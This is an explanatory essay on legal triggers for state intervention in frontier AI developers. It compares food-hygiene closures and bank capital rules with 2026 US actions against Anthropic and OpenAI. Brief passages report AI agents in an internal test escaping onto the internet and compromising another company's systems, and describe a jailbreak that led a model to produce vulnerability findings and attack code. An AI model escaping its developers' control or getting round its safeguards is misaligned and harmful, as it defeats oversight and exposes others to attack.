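# Statutory triggers for government intervention in frontier AI developers' operations

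## The parts of a step-in power

A statutory trigger is a circumstance, defined in law beforehand, that must exist before the state may restrict, halt, direct or take over a company's operations. Many countries have such triggers for banks, water and energy suppliers, nuclear plants and food businesses. Meeting a trigger allows a step-in, which is any state action that overrides management's control of operations, from issuing one binding instruction to running the company.

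Some statutes allow intervention only in listed circumstances, called enumerated triggers. Others give an official open-ended discretion to intervene, based on a broad judgement about "national security" or "the public interest", for example. A list can also end in a catch-all clause that covers unlisted circumstances of similar gravity, which gives the official some discretion.

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models ("providers" in EU law). In the United States, the most readily available powers over them are broad ones that lawmakers designed for other purposes. *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024) identifies the Defense Production Act, the export regulations and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, all of which predate the models, as among the most promising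 existing laws that the government might use on these companies.

### Duty, trigger, power and penalty

English food law contains a small but complete step-in power, with four elements that are easily confused. The first is the duty that *The Food Safety and Hygiene (England) Regulations 2013* (2013) places on every food business to comply with hygiene rules at all times. An officer who has reasonable grounds to believe that a business is failing in this duty may serve an improvement notice, which gives the business at least 14 days to fix the problem.

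To shut a kitchen on the spot, the officer needs a different trigger, which is an imminent risk of injury to health. Nobody has to prove that the business broke a hygiene rule, and no court has to convict anyone. The officer can then impose a prohibition, for instance on using the premises. Penalties are a separate matter for a court, which may fine a person guilty of an offence under the regulations or, in the more serious form of trial, imprison them for up to two years. A business that has satisfied the inspectors and reopened can still face prosecution, according to the Food Standards Agency's *Food Law Practice Guidance England* (2026).

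A breach of duty can be a trigger, as it is for the improvement notice, but a legislature can also choose a trigger that does not depend on fault. Or it can impose duties and penalties without creating any power to intervene. In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) reads the AI statutes of the American states this way: they require developers to report, assess or disclose, but give no official the power to interrupt a system in operation.

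### Six parts, in one restaurant

On 23 July 2026, council officers visited an Indian restaurant in the English town of Reading. The owners had invited them, hoping to improve on a hygiene score of 1. The officers found live rodents, rat droppings and gnawed bags of flour, and closed the restaurant the same day. Reading Borough Council's *Council closes town centre restaurant following serious rodent infestation* (2026) gives enough dates to trace all six parts of the power.

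Coverage determines who is subject to the power. The emergency provision applies to any food business, whatever its size, so AR Foods Ltd, the company behind the restaurant, could not argue that it fell outside the provision.

The triggering event is the circumstance that must have occurred. *The Food Safety and Hygiene (England) Regulations 2013* call it the health risk condition and tie it to three possible sources of risk: a process or treatment that the business uses, the construction of its premises or the use of its equipment, and the state or condition of its premises or equipment. Rats in a storeroom fit best under the third. Each source has its own prohibition. A dangerous process leads to a ban on that process, while a dangerous state of the premises leads to a ban on using them for any food business. The trigger therefore determines the scope of the remedy, which leaves the officer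 less to decide.

The next part is the finding, the formal decision by a named official or body that the trigger has been met. In Reading, an authorised officer made the finding based on what they saw in a single visit. The legal test is whether the officer "is satisfied" that the condition holds.

The order, a hygiene emergency prohibition notice, followed within hours. Such a notice is an emergency order in the strict sense because it is a binding instruction that takes effect before any hearing. Anyone who knowingly contravenes it commits an offence.

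Court review offsets the speed of the order. Under regulation 8 of *The Food Safety and Hygiene (England) Regulations 2013*, the notice lapses unless the officer applies to a magistrates' court within three days, excluding weekends and bank holidays. If the officer applies in time, the kitchen stays shut until the court decides. Reading's magistrates confirmed the closure on 31 July, eight days after the visit, and awarded the council £1,055 in costs. Portsmouth City Council inspected a mouse-infested business on 10 June and obtained a court order on 12 June (Portsmouth City Council, 2026), while a Liverpool shop that received its notice on 13 February waited until 25 February for its hearing (Liverpool Express, 2026). An owner may therefore lose nearly two weeks' trade before a court examines the evidence.

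For that reason, the regulations require the authority to compensate the business for its loss unless the officer applied to the court in time and the court declares that the health risk condition existed when the officer served the notice. The Food Standards Agency lists lost trade, spoilt food, lost goodwill and wages among the losses to count. The rule also gives officers a reason to seek court review. The agency notes that they may want to continue with the application even after the danger has gone, because a hearing makes a compensation claim less likely.

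The last part is a procedure for ending the order. Once the authority is satisfied that the business has done enough to remove the risk, it must issue a certificate within three days, which ends the prohibition. If the business asks for the certificate, the authority must answer within 14 days and give reasons for any refusal, which the business can appeal to the magistrates. In Reading, the officers returned on the morning of 4 August, found no remaining imminent risk and let the restaurant open, ending an episode that had lasted twelve days.

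Perez divides the subject differently, into the technical means of stopping something, the authority to do it, the evidence that justifies it, and the question of whose knowledge counts. Authority and evidence map fairly well onto the six parts, but the technical means do not, and they matter because a company may be unable to carry out a legally flawless order. Perez also surveyed forty instruments of AI governance across the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam. Seven contained binding requirements about stopping, and none gave a complete account of when operation may resume. By that count, writers of AI rules have neglected the sixth part, which takes up several paragraphs of the food regulations.

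### From a demand for records to public ownership

Officials can ask for voluntary compliance before using any formal power. English officers may accept a voluntary closure instead of serving a notice, but the owner then cannot appeal or claim compensation, and the officer cannot penalise the owner for reopening. The Liverpool shop had closed voluntarily but was trading again two days later, and the officers served a binding notice only after that.

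The mildest binding intervention is a demand for information. Food officers, for example, may enter premises, inspect records, check the operation of any computer that holds them and require the person in charge of the computer to help. Restricting access goes further, since it cuts some people off from a product while the business carries on. The United States government did this in June 2026, when it ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, though the company could comply only by withdrawing the models from everyone.

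Suspension temporarily stops an activity, or only slows it. For example, food officers may require establishments that need official approval, such as slaughterhouses, to operate more slowly or stop completely. A bill in Congress, the AI Kill Switch Act, would give the Department of Homeland Security a comparable choice between slowing and shutting down AI models after catastrophic incidents, according to TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026).

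A binding direction lets the state order a company to take action, whereas a suspension only lets it order the company to stop. Appointed management is a stronger power. In special administration, a court puts an administrator in charge of a company so that an essential service keeps running. In resolution, the authorities take over a failing bank and wind it down or restructure it outside ordinary insolvency. Food law stops short of appointed management, since a court may ban a convicted operator from managing any food business but does not appoint a replacement. Public ownership is the strongest power, because the state acquires the company or its assets and with them the right to decide everything.

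This ranking is based on how much of management's judgement the state replaces, so an order's rank does not show how much it will cost the firm. A direction to repair a drain may cost little, while a week's suspension can ruin a small firm. A legislature that reserves its strictest triggers for the top of the scale may therefore make expensive orders lower down too easy to issue.

### Precise or vague, may or must

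The health risk condition is a closed list, but its central words, "imminent risk of injury", are vague. Parliament could have set a more precise trigger for closure, such as a cold store being warmer than a stated temperature. That would have settled what counts as the event, but left open whether the officer must close the kitchen or may choose to.

The second choice is between a permissive trigger, which allows action, and a mandatory one, which requires it. Regulation 8 uses both on the same facts. An officer who is satisfied that the condition is fulfilled "may" impose the prohibition, while a court that is satisfied of it "shall" do so. The officer therefore has room for forbearance, a regulator's decision not to act although the grounds for action exist. The magistrates formally have no such discretion, but vague wording weakens a mandatory trigger by giving them a little in practice.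 Their duty arises only after they find the condition fulfilled, and a reluctant court can always conclude that the risk was not quite imminent.

A precise trigger closes that escape, but it may rely on a proxy that becomes less reliable, as has already happened in AI policy. California's SB 1047, a bill vetoed in 2024, would have covered models whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations, a threshold that a late amendment paired with a minimum training cost of $100 million. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) accepts that laws often use proxies but argues that this one was already becoming less reliable. In September 2024, the month of the veto, OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that outperformed many larger ones in coding and mathematics and almost certainly would have fallen below the threshold. Applying the threshold also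 requires someone to decide whether to count the computing used in failed training runs or in making synthetic training data.

SB 1047 used its numerical threshold to determine coverage, but a legislature that used such a threshold as the triggering event would face the same difficulty. For coverage, Ball and Ramakrishnan would look at the company instead of the model, for example at its yearly spending on AI research and development. That seems a better way to decide who is subject to a power, but it doesn't settle what must happen before anyone may use it.

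### What a frontier AI developer does

Ball and Ramakrishnan put the number of frontier AI developers in the United States at five to ten, each spending hundreds of millions or billions of dollars on its systems. A developer first trains a model, using large numbers of specialised chips to adjust it over weeks or months until it performs well. The trained model is made up of numbers called weights, and anyone with a copy of them and enough computing power can run it. Before release, the developer tests the model internally, sometimes with reduced safeguards to see what it can do. It then serves the model to customers. Running a trained model to produce outputs is called inference, and it takes place in data centres, which other companies may own. Rozenshtein (2026) points out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that when customers use a model remotely, its weights never leave the developer's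 servers.

The state could act at each of these points. It could halt a training run or require the developer to report on it. It could require better protection for the weights or forbid their transfer. It could ask for the results of internal tests, stop a test that is going wrong or delay a release. Once a model is in use, officials could restrict who uses it, or order the developer or the data centre's owner to take it offline. If the developer has published the weights, however, an order to the developer would not stop other people from running their own copies.

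Either a model's capabilities or an event could trigger a step-in power. For capabilities, *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025), which is about China, proposes that developers announce in advance which dangerous capabilities they test for and which results would set off a stronger response. For events, several US state laws and bills use the term "critical safety incident" for an occurrence that a frontier developer must report. One possible triggering event is loss of control, in which a model acts against the intentions of its developer or operator and they cannot reliably direct or stop it. The definition of catastrophic risk in California's SB 53, in the text published by Counsel Stack, includes something similar, a model's "evading the control of its frontier developer or user".

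Such an event can happen before a model is released. In July 2026, during an internal test at OpenAI, about 1,200 AI agents (models that use software tools to carry out tasks on their own) got out onto the open internet, and 700 of them compromised the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Perez adds that Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from. A step-in power that began only at release would not have covered this incident.

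The officers in Reading had an easier task than a regulator of AI developers would. Anyone can recognise a rat as evidence, and locking one door protected every customer. With an AI developer, the evidence may lie in tests that only the company has run, and whatever needs to be stopped may be running in several places. Can a legislature still write a workable list of triggers for these companies, and how do they differ from the banks, utilities and plants that such lists already cover?

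## Interventions in AI companies without listed triggers

Congress has passed no law that lists when officials may intervene in a frontier AI developer's business, but the United States government did so three times in the first half of 2026. The Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, declared Anthropic a risk to its supply chain. The Commerce Department restricted access to Anthropic's two newest models, and the administration asked OpenAI to hold back a release. The Commerce order came closest to a step-in because it overrode a company's decision about who could use its product.

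### The directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the two share one underlying model that can find and exploit software flaws more effectively than any other model. Fable 5 went on general release with classifiers, smaller AI systems that block dangerous requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, so Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work.

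Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets round its safeguards. Their prompts led Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an attack. The government learned of their report, and accounts differ on what happened next. According to Rozenshtein, David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, claimed that the administration asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model and that the company refused. An official told Axios that the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release, according to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the day of the order, does not mention such a request.

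The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on Friday 12 June. It immediately barred all foreign nationals, including some of Anthropic's own employees, from using either model inside or outside the United States. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5* (2026) noted that Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time and that a breach carried criminal and civil penalties. The company therefore withdrew both models from all customers, including Americans, but kept its other models available. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) urged businesses to search their software for connections to the two models, because an internal tool might automatically pass a foreign employee's request to one of them.

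Officials gave no details of their security concern in the letter. Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which essentially meant asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. It called the vulnerabilities minor and already known. In later tests, it found that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried could produce the same attack demonstration. If Anthropic is right, attackers could get elsewhere anything the order kept from them. Anthropic had the most to gain from these results, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts also urged Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to lift the restrictions. Sacks, by contrast, said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon".

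It is also unclear who made the finding. Jeffrey Kessler heads the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of Commerce that administers export controls. At a July House hearing reported by S&P Global (2026), he said the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks". When a member asked whether BIS had done the analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body elsewhere in the department. Yet Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Both statements can be true because strong safeguards may still have a dangerous gap, but only the assessment Commerce relied on would show whether these did.

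Anthropic trained a new classifier that it says blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases, though the classifier also flags more harmless coding requests. On 26 June the government approved the return of Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations. On 30 June Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence for either model, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic also promised the government early access to future models that matter for national security, staff to help test them, and computing power for government research.

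According to Bove (2026), Lutnick's public explanation was that the government had spent two weeks making sure Fable had "alignment" with American interests. Anthropic had to negotiate, whereas a closed kitchen can reopen once the risk is gone. Outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic's promises were a condition of getting its models back.

### The "is informed" letter

An agency normally has to publish a proposal and invite comments before it makes a new rule. BIS can avoid this delay by sending an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice telling one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Bullock and colleagues describe an earlier example from August 2022, when BIS told the chip maker Nvidia that it needed a licence, effective immediately, to export certain chips to China and Russia. Such a letter formally forbids only unlicensed exports, and the company may apply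 for a licence, but the immediate effect on a product already in use around the world is a ban.

The June directive was a letter of this kind. Commerce did not publish it, and Perez still described it as unpublished in October, but Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* reports that Bloomberg printed the text on 16 June. Perez notes that the government disclosed no specific national-security finding, so the public can examine the order's legal basis but not the facts behind it.

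Commerce cited two provisions. Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach a "military-intelligence" use or user. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets it impose interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. The power therefore had some trigger, but Commerce, the department seeking to use it, judges whether a risk is "unacceptable" or a technology "essential".

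These conditions did not confine the order either. *Harvard Law Review* points out that section 744.22 concerns a defined set of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, while the ban covered everyone except US citizens and lawful residents. A Norwegian engineer in Oslo lost access along with a Russian intelligence officer. Commerce did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models would serve or tie the breadth of the ban to the stated risk.

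A more basic doubt is whether export law covers the use of a model at all. Under the regulations, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States can count as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. But someone who uses Fable 5 sends a prompt and receives an answer without seeing the model's weights or code. Harvard Law Review calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat this as a release. BIS has treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations. The deemed-export rule also excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled recipient can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

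Commerce could reply that access does leak the technology. In distillation, a rival asks a model a very large number of questions and trains its own model on the answers, and Anthropic has complained of Chinese companies doing this. Rozenshtein suggests another argument, that an answer containing information needed to build a cyberattack tool could itself count as controlled technology. However, he also notes that in January the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend export law to remote use, which it would have had little need to do if the law already covered such use. A company called Legion Legaltech challenged the directive in court on 23 June, a week before Commerce lifted it.

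### Anthropic as a supply-chain risk

In a contract dispute with Anthropic, the Defense Department wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic refused to drop its limits on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), he threatened either to declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk and exclude it from government work, or to declare it essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the limits.

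On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even if it was unrelated to the military. Like any customer, a government may choose its suppliers, but ordering other companies not to deal with one of them is closer to a sanction.

Hegseth relied on two statutes, which led to two lawsuits. In a brief to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit, Anthropic (2026) identifies the statutes as 10 U.S.C. § 3252, at issue in the California case, and 41 U.S.C. § 4713, at issue in the Washington case.

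In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the § 3252 designation on 26 March and, as MeriTalk reported, blocked it permanently on 27 August. The government's whole justification was a four-page memorandum that officials wrote after two of the three actions it was supposed to support. The department first relied on the claim that Anthropic kept backdoor access to its models once they were in military systems, but then retreated from it and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque AI model. Its remaining justification was a lack of trust, which it attributed to Anthropic's hostility in the press. Judge Lin found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its speech and denied it due process. She also found that Anthropic did not meet the statute's definition of a supply-chain risk, which gave her a standard for reviewing the memorandum even in a national-security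 case.

The appeals judges in Washington have been more deferential. On 8 April they declined to pause the § 4713 designation, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). Their order, quoted by longform.social, weighed the financial harm to one company against the danger of judges managing how the military obtains vital technology "during an active military conflict". Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reported that two of the three judges questioned at the 19 May hearing whether a court could second-guess Hegseth's decision.

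Anthropic's position is therefore only partly resolved. The Washington case was still open when Judge Lin ruled, and Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) predicted that the government would appeal her decision. Emil Michael, an under secretary at the department, afterwards insisted that the company was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk", as the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a 'supply chain risk' despite court ruling* reported. He did not name a statute, but his statement is consistent with the § 4713 designation remaining in force. The ruling left the department free to change suppliers lawfully, and the department planned to finish removing Anthropic's products by 30 September, according to Outlook Business' *A US judge has blocked the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic*.

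### What two emergency statutes require

The power that Hegseth threatened to use instead comes from the Defense Production Act, which dates from the Korean War. Bullock and colleagues explain that the President can use it to make companies put certain contracts ahead of others, and to allocate materials, services and facilities, to promote "the national defense". Congress has repeatedly widened the meaning of that phrase. The President must act for that purpose, but no particular event has to occur first. The Act also lets him demand information, and the Biden administration used this power to require reports from AI developers. Congress set more exact conditions for subsidies than for priority contracts. Before granting a subsidy, the President must personally determine, among other things, that the product is essential to national defence and that a subsidy is the most cost-effective way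 to get it.

The Defense Production Act is poorly suited to stopping a developer's work, because Congress designed it to increase production. Bullock and colleagues think officials could conceivably order a developer to prioritize other work over a dangerous model, but they call that an unprecedentedly aggressive use of the Act. They give September 2025 as its expiry date, so any use after that depends on Congress renewing it.

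The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) has conditions that look more like triggers. The President must first declare a national emergency over a threat to national security, foreign policy or the economy that comes wholly or substantially from outside the United States. The President may then investigate, regulate or prohibit transactions that involve a foreign country or national. These powers do not cover personal communications or "informational materials", which might include a model's answers.

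Having to declare an emergency does little to restrain presidents from using the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA). Bullock and colleagues counted 71 emergencies that presidents had declared under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, and IEEPA was the sole or main statute behind 65 of them. IEEPA's requirement that the threat come at least substantially from abroad is a more serious obstacle, since a dangerous model that an American company trains and sells at home may pose a threat with no foreign origin.

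The Supreme Court also limited the president's power under IEEPA in February 2026, when it held in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that the power to regulate imports does not include a power to impose tariffs. An order forbidding foreigners to use a model would be easier to defend than the tariffs were, because the Act expressly mentions prohibiting transactions with foreign nationals. A domestic licensing system for AI based on the word "regulate" would face the same objection as the tariffs. The ruling concerned IEEPA, so it does not settle what Commerce may do under export law, but opponents of a broad reading of that law can use its reasoning.

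### Voluntary rules with export controls behind them

President Trump signed Executive Order 14,409 ten days before the letter to Anthropic. It directs federal agencies to set up a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to frontier models up to 30 days before release. Perez quotes section 3(c), under which nothing in that section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing new models. The order also directs the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. But it gives no official the power to halt a developer's model, so it supplied no authority for the June directive.

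OpenAI's experience shows that officials can restrict a model's release without issuing an order. In June the administration asked the company to limit its new model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners, DW reported. OpenAI complied under protest and delayed the wider release, which took place in early July according to press reports that Perez cites. He attributes the government's leverage to voluntary agreements for government testing of models, first made in August 2024. Because the government issued no order, it did not have to make a finding, and OpenAI had no decision to appeal. The request also became public while Fable 5 was still offline, which probably made OpenAI less willing to refuse.

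At the July hearing, Representative Ami Bera asked Kessler whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward. Kessler replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the executive order's pathway. The framework is therefore voluntary only in form, because developers who leave it risk an export ban.

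In late September the leading developers signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Tam, in *United States*, lists it among the voluntary safeguards that the administration has preferred to binding rules. A company that ignores the accord breaks no law, and a voluntary agreement cannot give officials the power to stop models if Congress has not granted it.

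In October, Michael, by then also a vice chair of the White House's Super Intelligence Force, vowed to use export controls and other executive tools against developers that do not cooperate, according to The Information's *Pentagon's Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don't Cooperate*. The South Korean broadcaster SBS reports in *백악관 SIF 공동의장 "정부 비협조 AI 기업 제어할 것"* that he gave the June directive as an example. Yet section 744.22 is about the risk of military-intelligence use, and a company can be uncooperative without creating that risk.

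On 4 November Michael promised that within "the next week or two" the task force would set out all the federal laws and regulations that apply to AI developers, according to The Straits Times' *US Pentagon chief tech officer says government will detail laws*. He warned that without such a framework, Congress might write a regulation that "could kill the industry". Later that month Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation" of AI. Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* noted that he spoke days after Commerce introduced licensing rules to keep Chinese companies from using American chips in five other countries. The administration seems to object to general rules for developers but remains willing to issue targeted controls.

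### The case for open-ended powers

Officials' strongest practical argument for open-ended discretion is speed. Attackers can use a jailbreak on the day they learn of it, while rulemaking takes months. Kessler told the House committee that his bureau can send an "is informed" letter without the formal approval of the State, Defense and Energy departments, which it would need in licensing. This let Commerce act three days after Anthropic's release. But officials can also act quickly under a closed list of triggers, as the officers in Reading did when they shut a kitchen on the day of their visit.

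Secrecy is partly justified, because a public order that explained a working jailbreak would teach it to attackers, and a confidential letter avoids this. But that doesn't justify withholding the details from the developer, who has to fix the problem. Secrecy also hides unequal treatment. Rozenshtein relays reports that the government had no plans to restrict other models with comparable cyber capabilities, and Hegseth publicly celebrated the order against Anthropic, which was suing his department. Neither proves that Commerce acted out of spite, but Anthropic's suspicion is hard to dispel without published reasons.

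Defenders of the Pentagon add that the government must be able to rely on its suppliers. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) argues that Judge Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a supplier of critical AI reserves control over lawful military uses. But he agrees with her that invoking "national security" cannot end judicial review. His argument better supports a right to change suppliers than an order for every contractor to cut ties with a particular supplier.

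The critics come from both parties. At the July hearing, the Democrat Gregory Meeks objected to policy made through private letters to individual companies, and the Republican Keith Self asked whether Congress should scrutinise the bureau's policies before funding more enforcement. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, complains that the executive can withdraw a model without meeting any threshold, publishing reasons or facing an appeal. That overstates the law, since Commerce did cite a statute and Judge Lin did strike down a designation, but it fairly describes Anthropic's position on the evening of 12 June. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, provided it does so through a statutory process "grounded in technical facts".

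The need to meet unforeseen threats is the strongest argument for intervention powers without listed triggers. After the United States restricted exports of advanced chips in October 2022, Nvidia modified two of its products to comply and sold the new versions to China. The government banned those exports too a year later. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo warned that if companies redesigned a chip around a particular cut-off, she would control it "the very next day". Companies can work around a fixed list in this way, and officials with broad powers can respond quickly.

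The June directive is a weak example of an unforeseen threat. When Anthropic released Fable 5, it said someone would probably find a jailbreak, so a legislature could have anticipated the event and specified how serious a jailbreak must be before officials may act. Anthropic is now drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Its current proposal scores a jailbreak on how much it lets an attacker do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it assists, how much effort it takes to use and how easily others could find it. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score low on the first measure because other models could already do the same things.

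## Measured triggers in banking law

Banking law has the most developed system of listed triggers, and in the United States an important part of it depends on numbers. Congress adopted this approach in 1991, after a decade of failures among banks and thrifts (savings institutions). *Bank and Thrift Regulation* (1996), a report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), puts the losses to the deposit insurance funds at more than $125 billion.

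Part of the problem was forbearance. GAO's pre-reform testimony, *Bank Supervision*, reported that regulators could and should have acted more strongly in 37 of 72 cases. Troubled banks were more likely to improve when regulators used the strongest measures available. Regulators have a reason to wait, since closing a bank causes immediate trouble and the bank might still recover. GAO asked for a "tripwire system" that would force regulators to act on specific unsafe practices. Congress required standards for such practices but tied the most drastic compulsory steps to a bank's capital.

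### Five categories of capital

Capital is the part of a bank's funding, mostly shareholders' money, that the bank does not have to repay on demand or at a fixed date. It absorbs losses before they reach depositors or their insurer. Under prompt corrective action (12 U.S.C. § 1831o), regulators sort banks into five categories by capital and must treat banks in lower categories more severely.

The table gives the thresholds for nationally chartered banks as of July 2026, from eCFR's *Capital measures and capital categories*. Three of the ratios compare capital with risk-weighted assets, which count a risky loan more heavily than a safe bond. Common equity is the narrowest measure of capital. Tier 1 adds some other permanent funding, and total capital also includes items such as certain long-term debt. The leverage ratio compares tier 1 capital with unweighted total assets.

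| Category | Total capital | Tier 1 | Common equity | Leverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | 10% or more | 8% or more | 6.5% or more | 5% or more |
| Adequately capitalised | 8% or more | 6% or more | 4.5% or more | 4% or more |
| Undercapitalised | below 8% | below 6% | below 4.5% | below 4% |
| Significantly undercapitalised | below 6% | below 4% | below 3% | below 3% |

A bank that fails even one test drops out of the top two categories and becomes undercapitalised. The largest banks face an additional leverage test. A bank falls into the fifth category, critically undercapitalised, when its tangible equity is 2 per cent or less of its total assets, whatever its other ratios. Tangible equity leaves out most assets, such as goodwill, that would be hard to sell if the bank failed. Congress let the regulators set the thresholds but barred them from setting this one below 2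 per cent.

### One bank's fall

Suppose a bank has $1,000 million of assets, which count as $700 million after risk weighting. It has $60 million of common equity, all of it tangible, and $12 million of lower-quality capital. It then makes a series of bad loans. For simplicity, assume each dollar it loses reduces its equity, assets and risk-weighted assets by a dollar.

| Losses so far | Total capital | Tier 1 and common equity | Equity to assets | Category |
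|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.3% | 8.6% | 6.0% | Well capitalised |
| $15 million | 8.3% | 6.6% | 4.6% | Adequately capitalised |
| $25 million | 7.0% | 5.2% | 3.6% | Undercapitalised |
| $35 million | 5.6% | 3.8% | 2.6% | Significantly undercapitalised |
| $41 million | 4.7% | 2.9% | 1.98% | Critically undercapitalised |

After the first $15 million of losses, the bank can operate much as before, though it may not pay a dividend that would make it undercapitalised. Once losses reach $25 million, it generally has 45 days to submit a plan for restoring its capital, and the regulator generally has 60 days to decide on it. Until the regulator accepts the plan, the bank may not let its average assets grow from one quarter to the next. It also needs approval to buy a company, open a branch or enter a new line of business. Any parent company must guarantee that the bank will follow the plan.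 The guarantee is capped at the amount needed to restore the bank's capital or 5 per cent of the bank's assets (about $49 million here), whichever is less.

At $35 million of losses, the regulator has to choose at least one measure from a statutory list. It can make the bank shrink, drop a risky activity or dismiss directors. It must restrict the bank's dealings with affiliated companies, limit the interest it offers depositors and require it to sell shares or merge, unless the regulator determines that these measures would not help. Executives need written approval for any bonus. The list ends with a catch-all clause, so the numerical trigger determines when the regulator must act but leaves it some discretion over what to order.

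Once the bank loses the final $6 million, the regulator must within 90 days appoint a receiver to take over the bank, or a conservator if the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures the deposits, agrees. On paper the bank still has $19 million of equity, so closing it promptly should protect the insurance fund.

The regulator may avoid closing the bank only if it documents why some other action would work better and the FDIC agrees. That decision lapses after another 90 days unless the regulator renews it. If the bank is still critically undercapitalised on average in the calendar quarter that begins 270 days after it first became so, the regulator must appoint a receiver, with a narrow exception. To qualify, the bank must have positive net worth, be following an approved plan, be profitable or have sustainably rising earnings, and be reducing its share of bad loans. The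 heads of both agencies must also certify that they do not expect it to fail. Regulators can therefore still delay closure, but named officials must put their reasons on record. If a failure costs the fund more than $50 million, an inspector general must generally investigate how the regulator supervised the bank.

Regulators can also treat a bank in an unsafe condition as if it were one category lower, after notice and an opportunity for a hearing. They cannot use this power to move a bank into the critical category, so only the 2 per cent ratio triggers the deadline for that category. Section 1831o expressly preserves regulators' other powers, so they can still act in situations that prompt corrective action does not cover. The main effect of prompt corrective action is to require them to act once a bank's capital has fallen far enough.

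### Failing or likely to fail

European law relies more on judgement. Under Article 32 of the EU's Bank Recovery and Resolution Directive, authorities may put a bank into resolution only if it is failing or likely to fail, there is no reasonable prospect that a private rescue or supervisory action would prevent the failure in time, and resolution is necessary in the public interest.

The directive lists four circumstances in which a bank counts as failing or likely to fail:

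- It has breached, or will soon breach, the requirements of its licence seriously enough to justify withdrawing it.
- Its assets are, or will soon be, worth less than its liabilities.
- It cannot, or soon will not be able to, pay its debts when they fall due.
- It needs extraordinary public support, apart from certain temporary help for solvent banks.

This is a closed list, but the words "in the near future" in the first three circumstances require a forecast. The directive requires "objective elements" to support it. An authority can therefore intervene before a bank runs out of money, even if its capital ratios still look healthy. Prompt corrective action has no equivalent compulsory trigger for a sudden loss of cash.

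The public-interest condition gives authorities more room. Until now, resolution has counted as in the public interest if it is needed to achieve aims such as financial stability or depositor protection and ordinary insolvency would not achieve them "to the same extent". Authorities seldom used resolution for smaller and medium-sized banks, and governments often paid for rescues outside the resolution process. The preamble to a 2026 amending directive, in the Spanish text published in the official gazette BOE, attributes this partly to poor incentives and notes that authorities have not always used their wide discretion as legislators intended.

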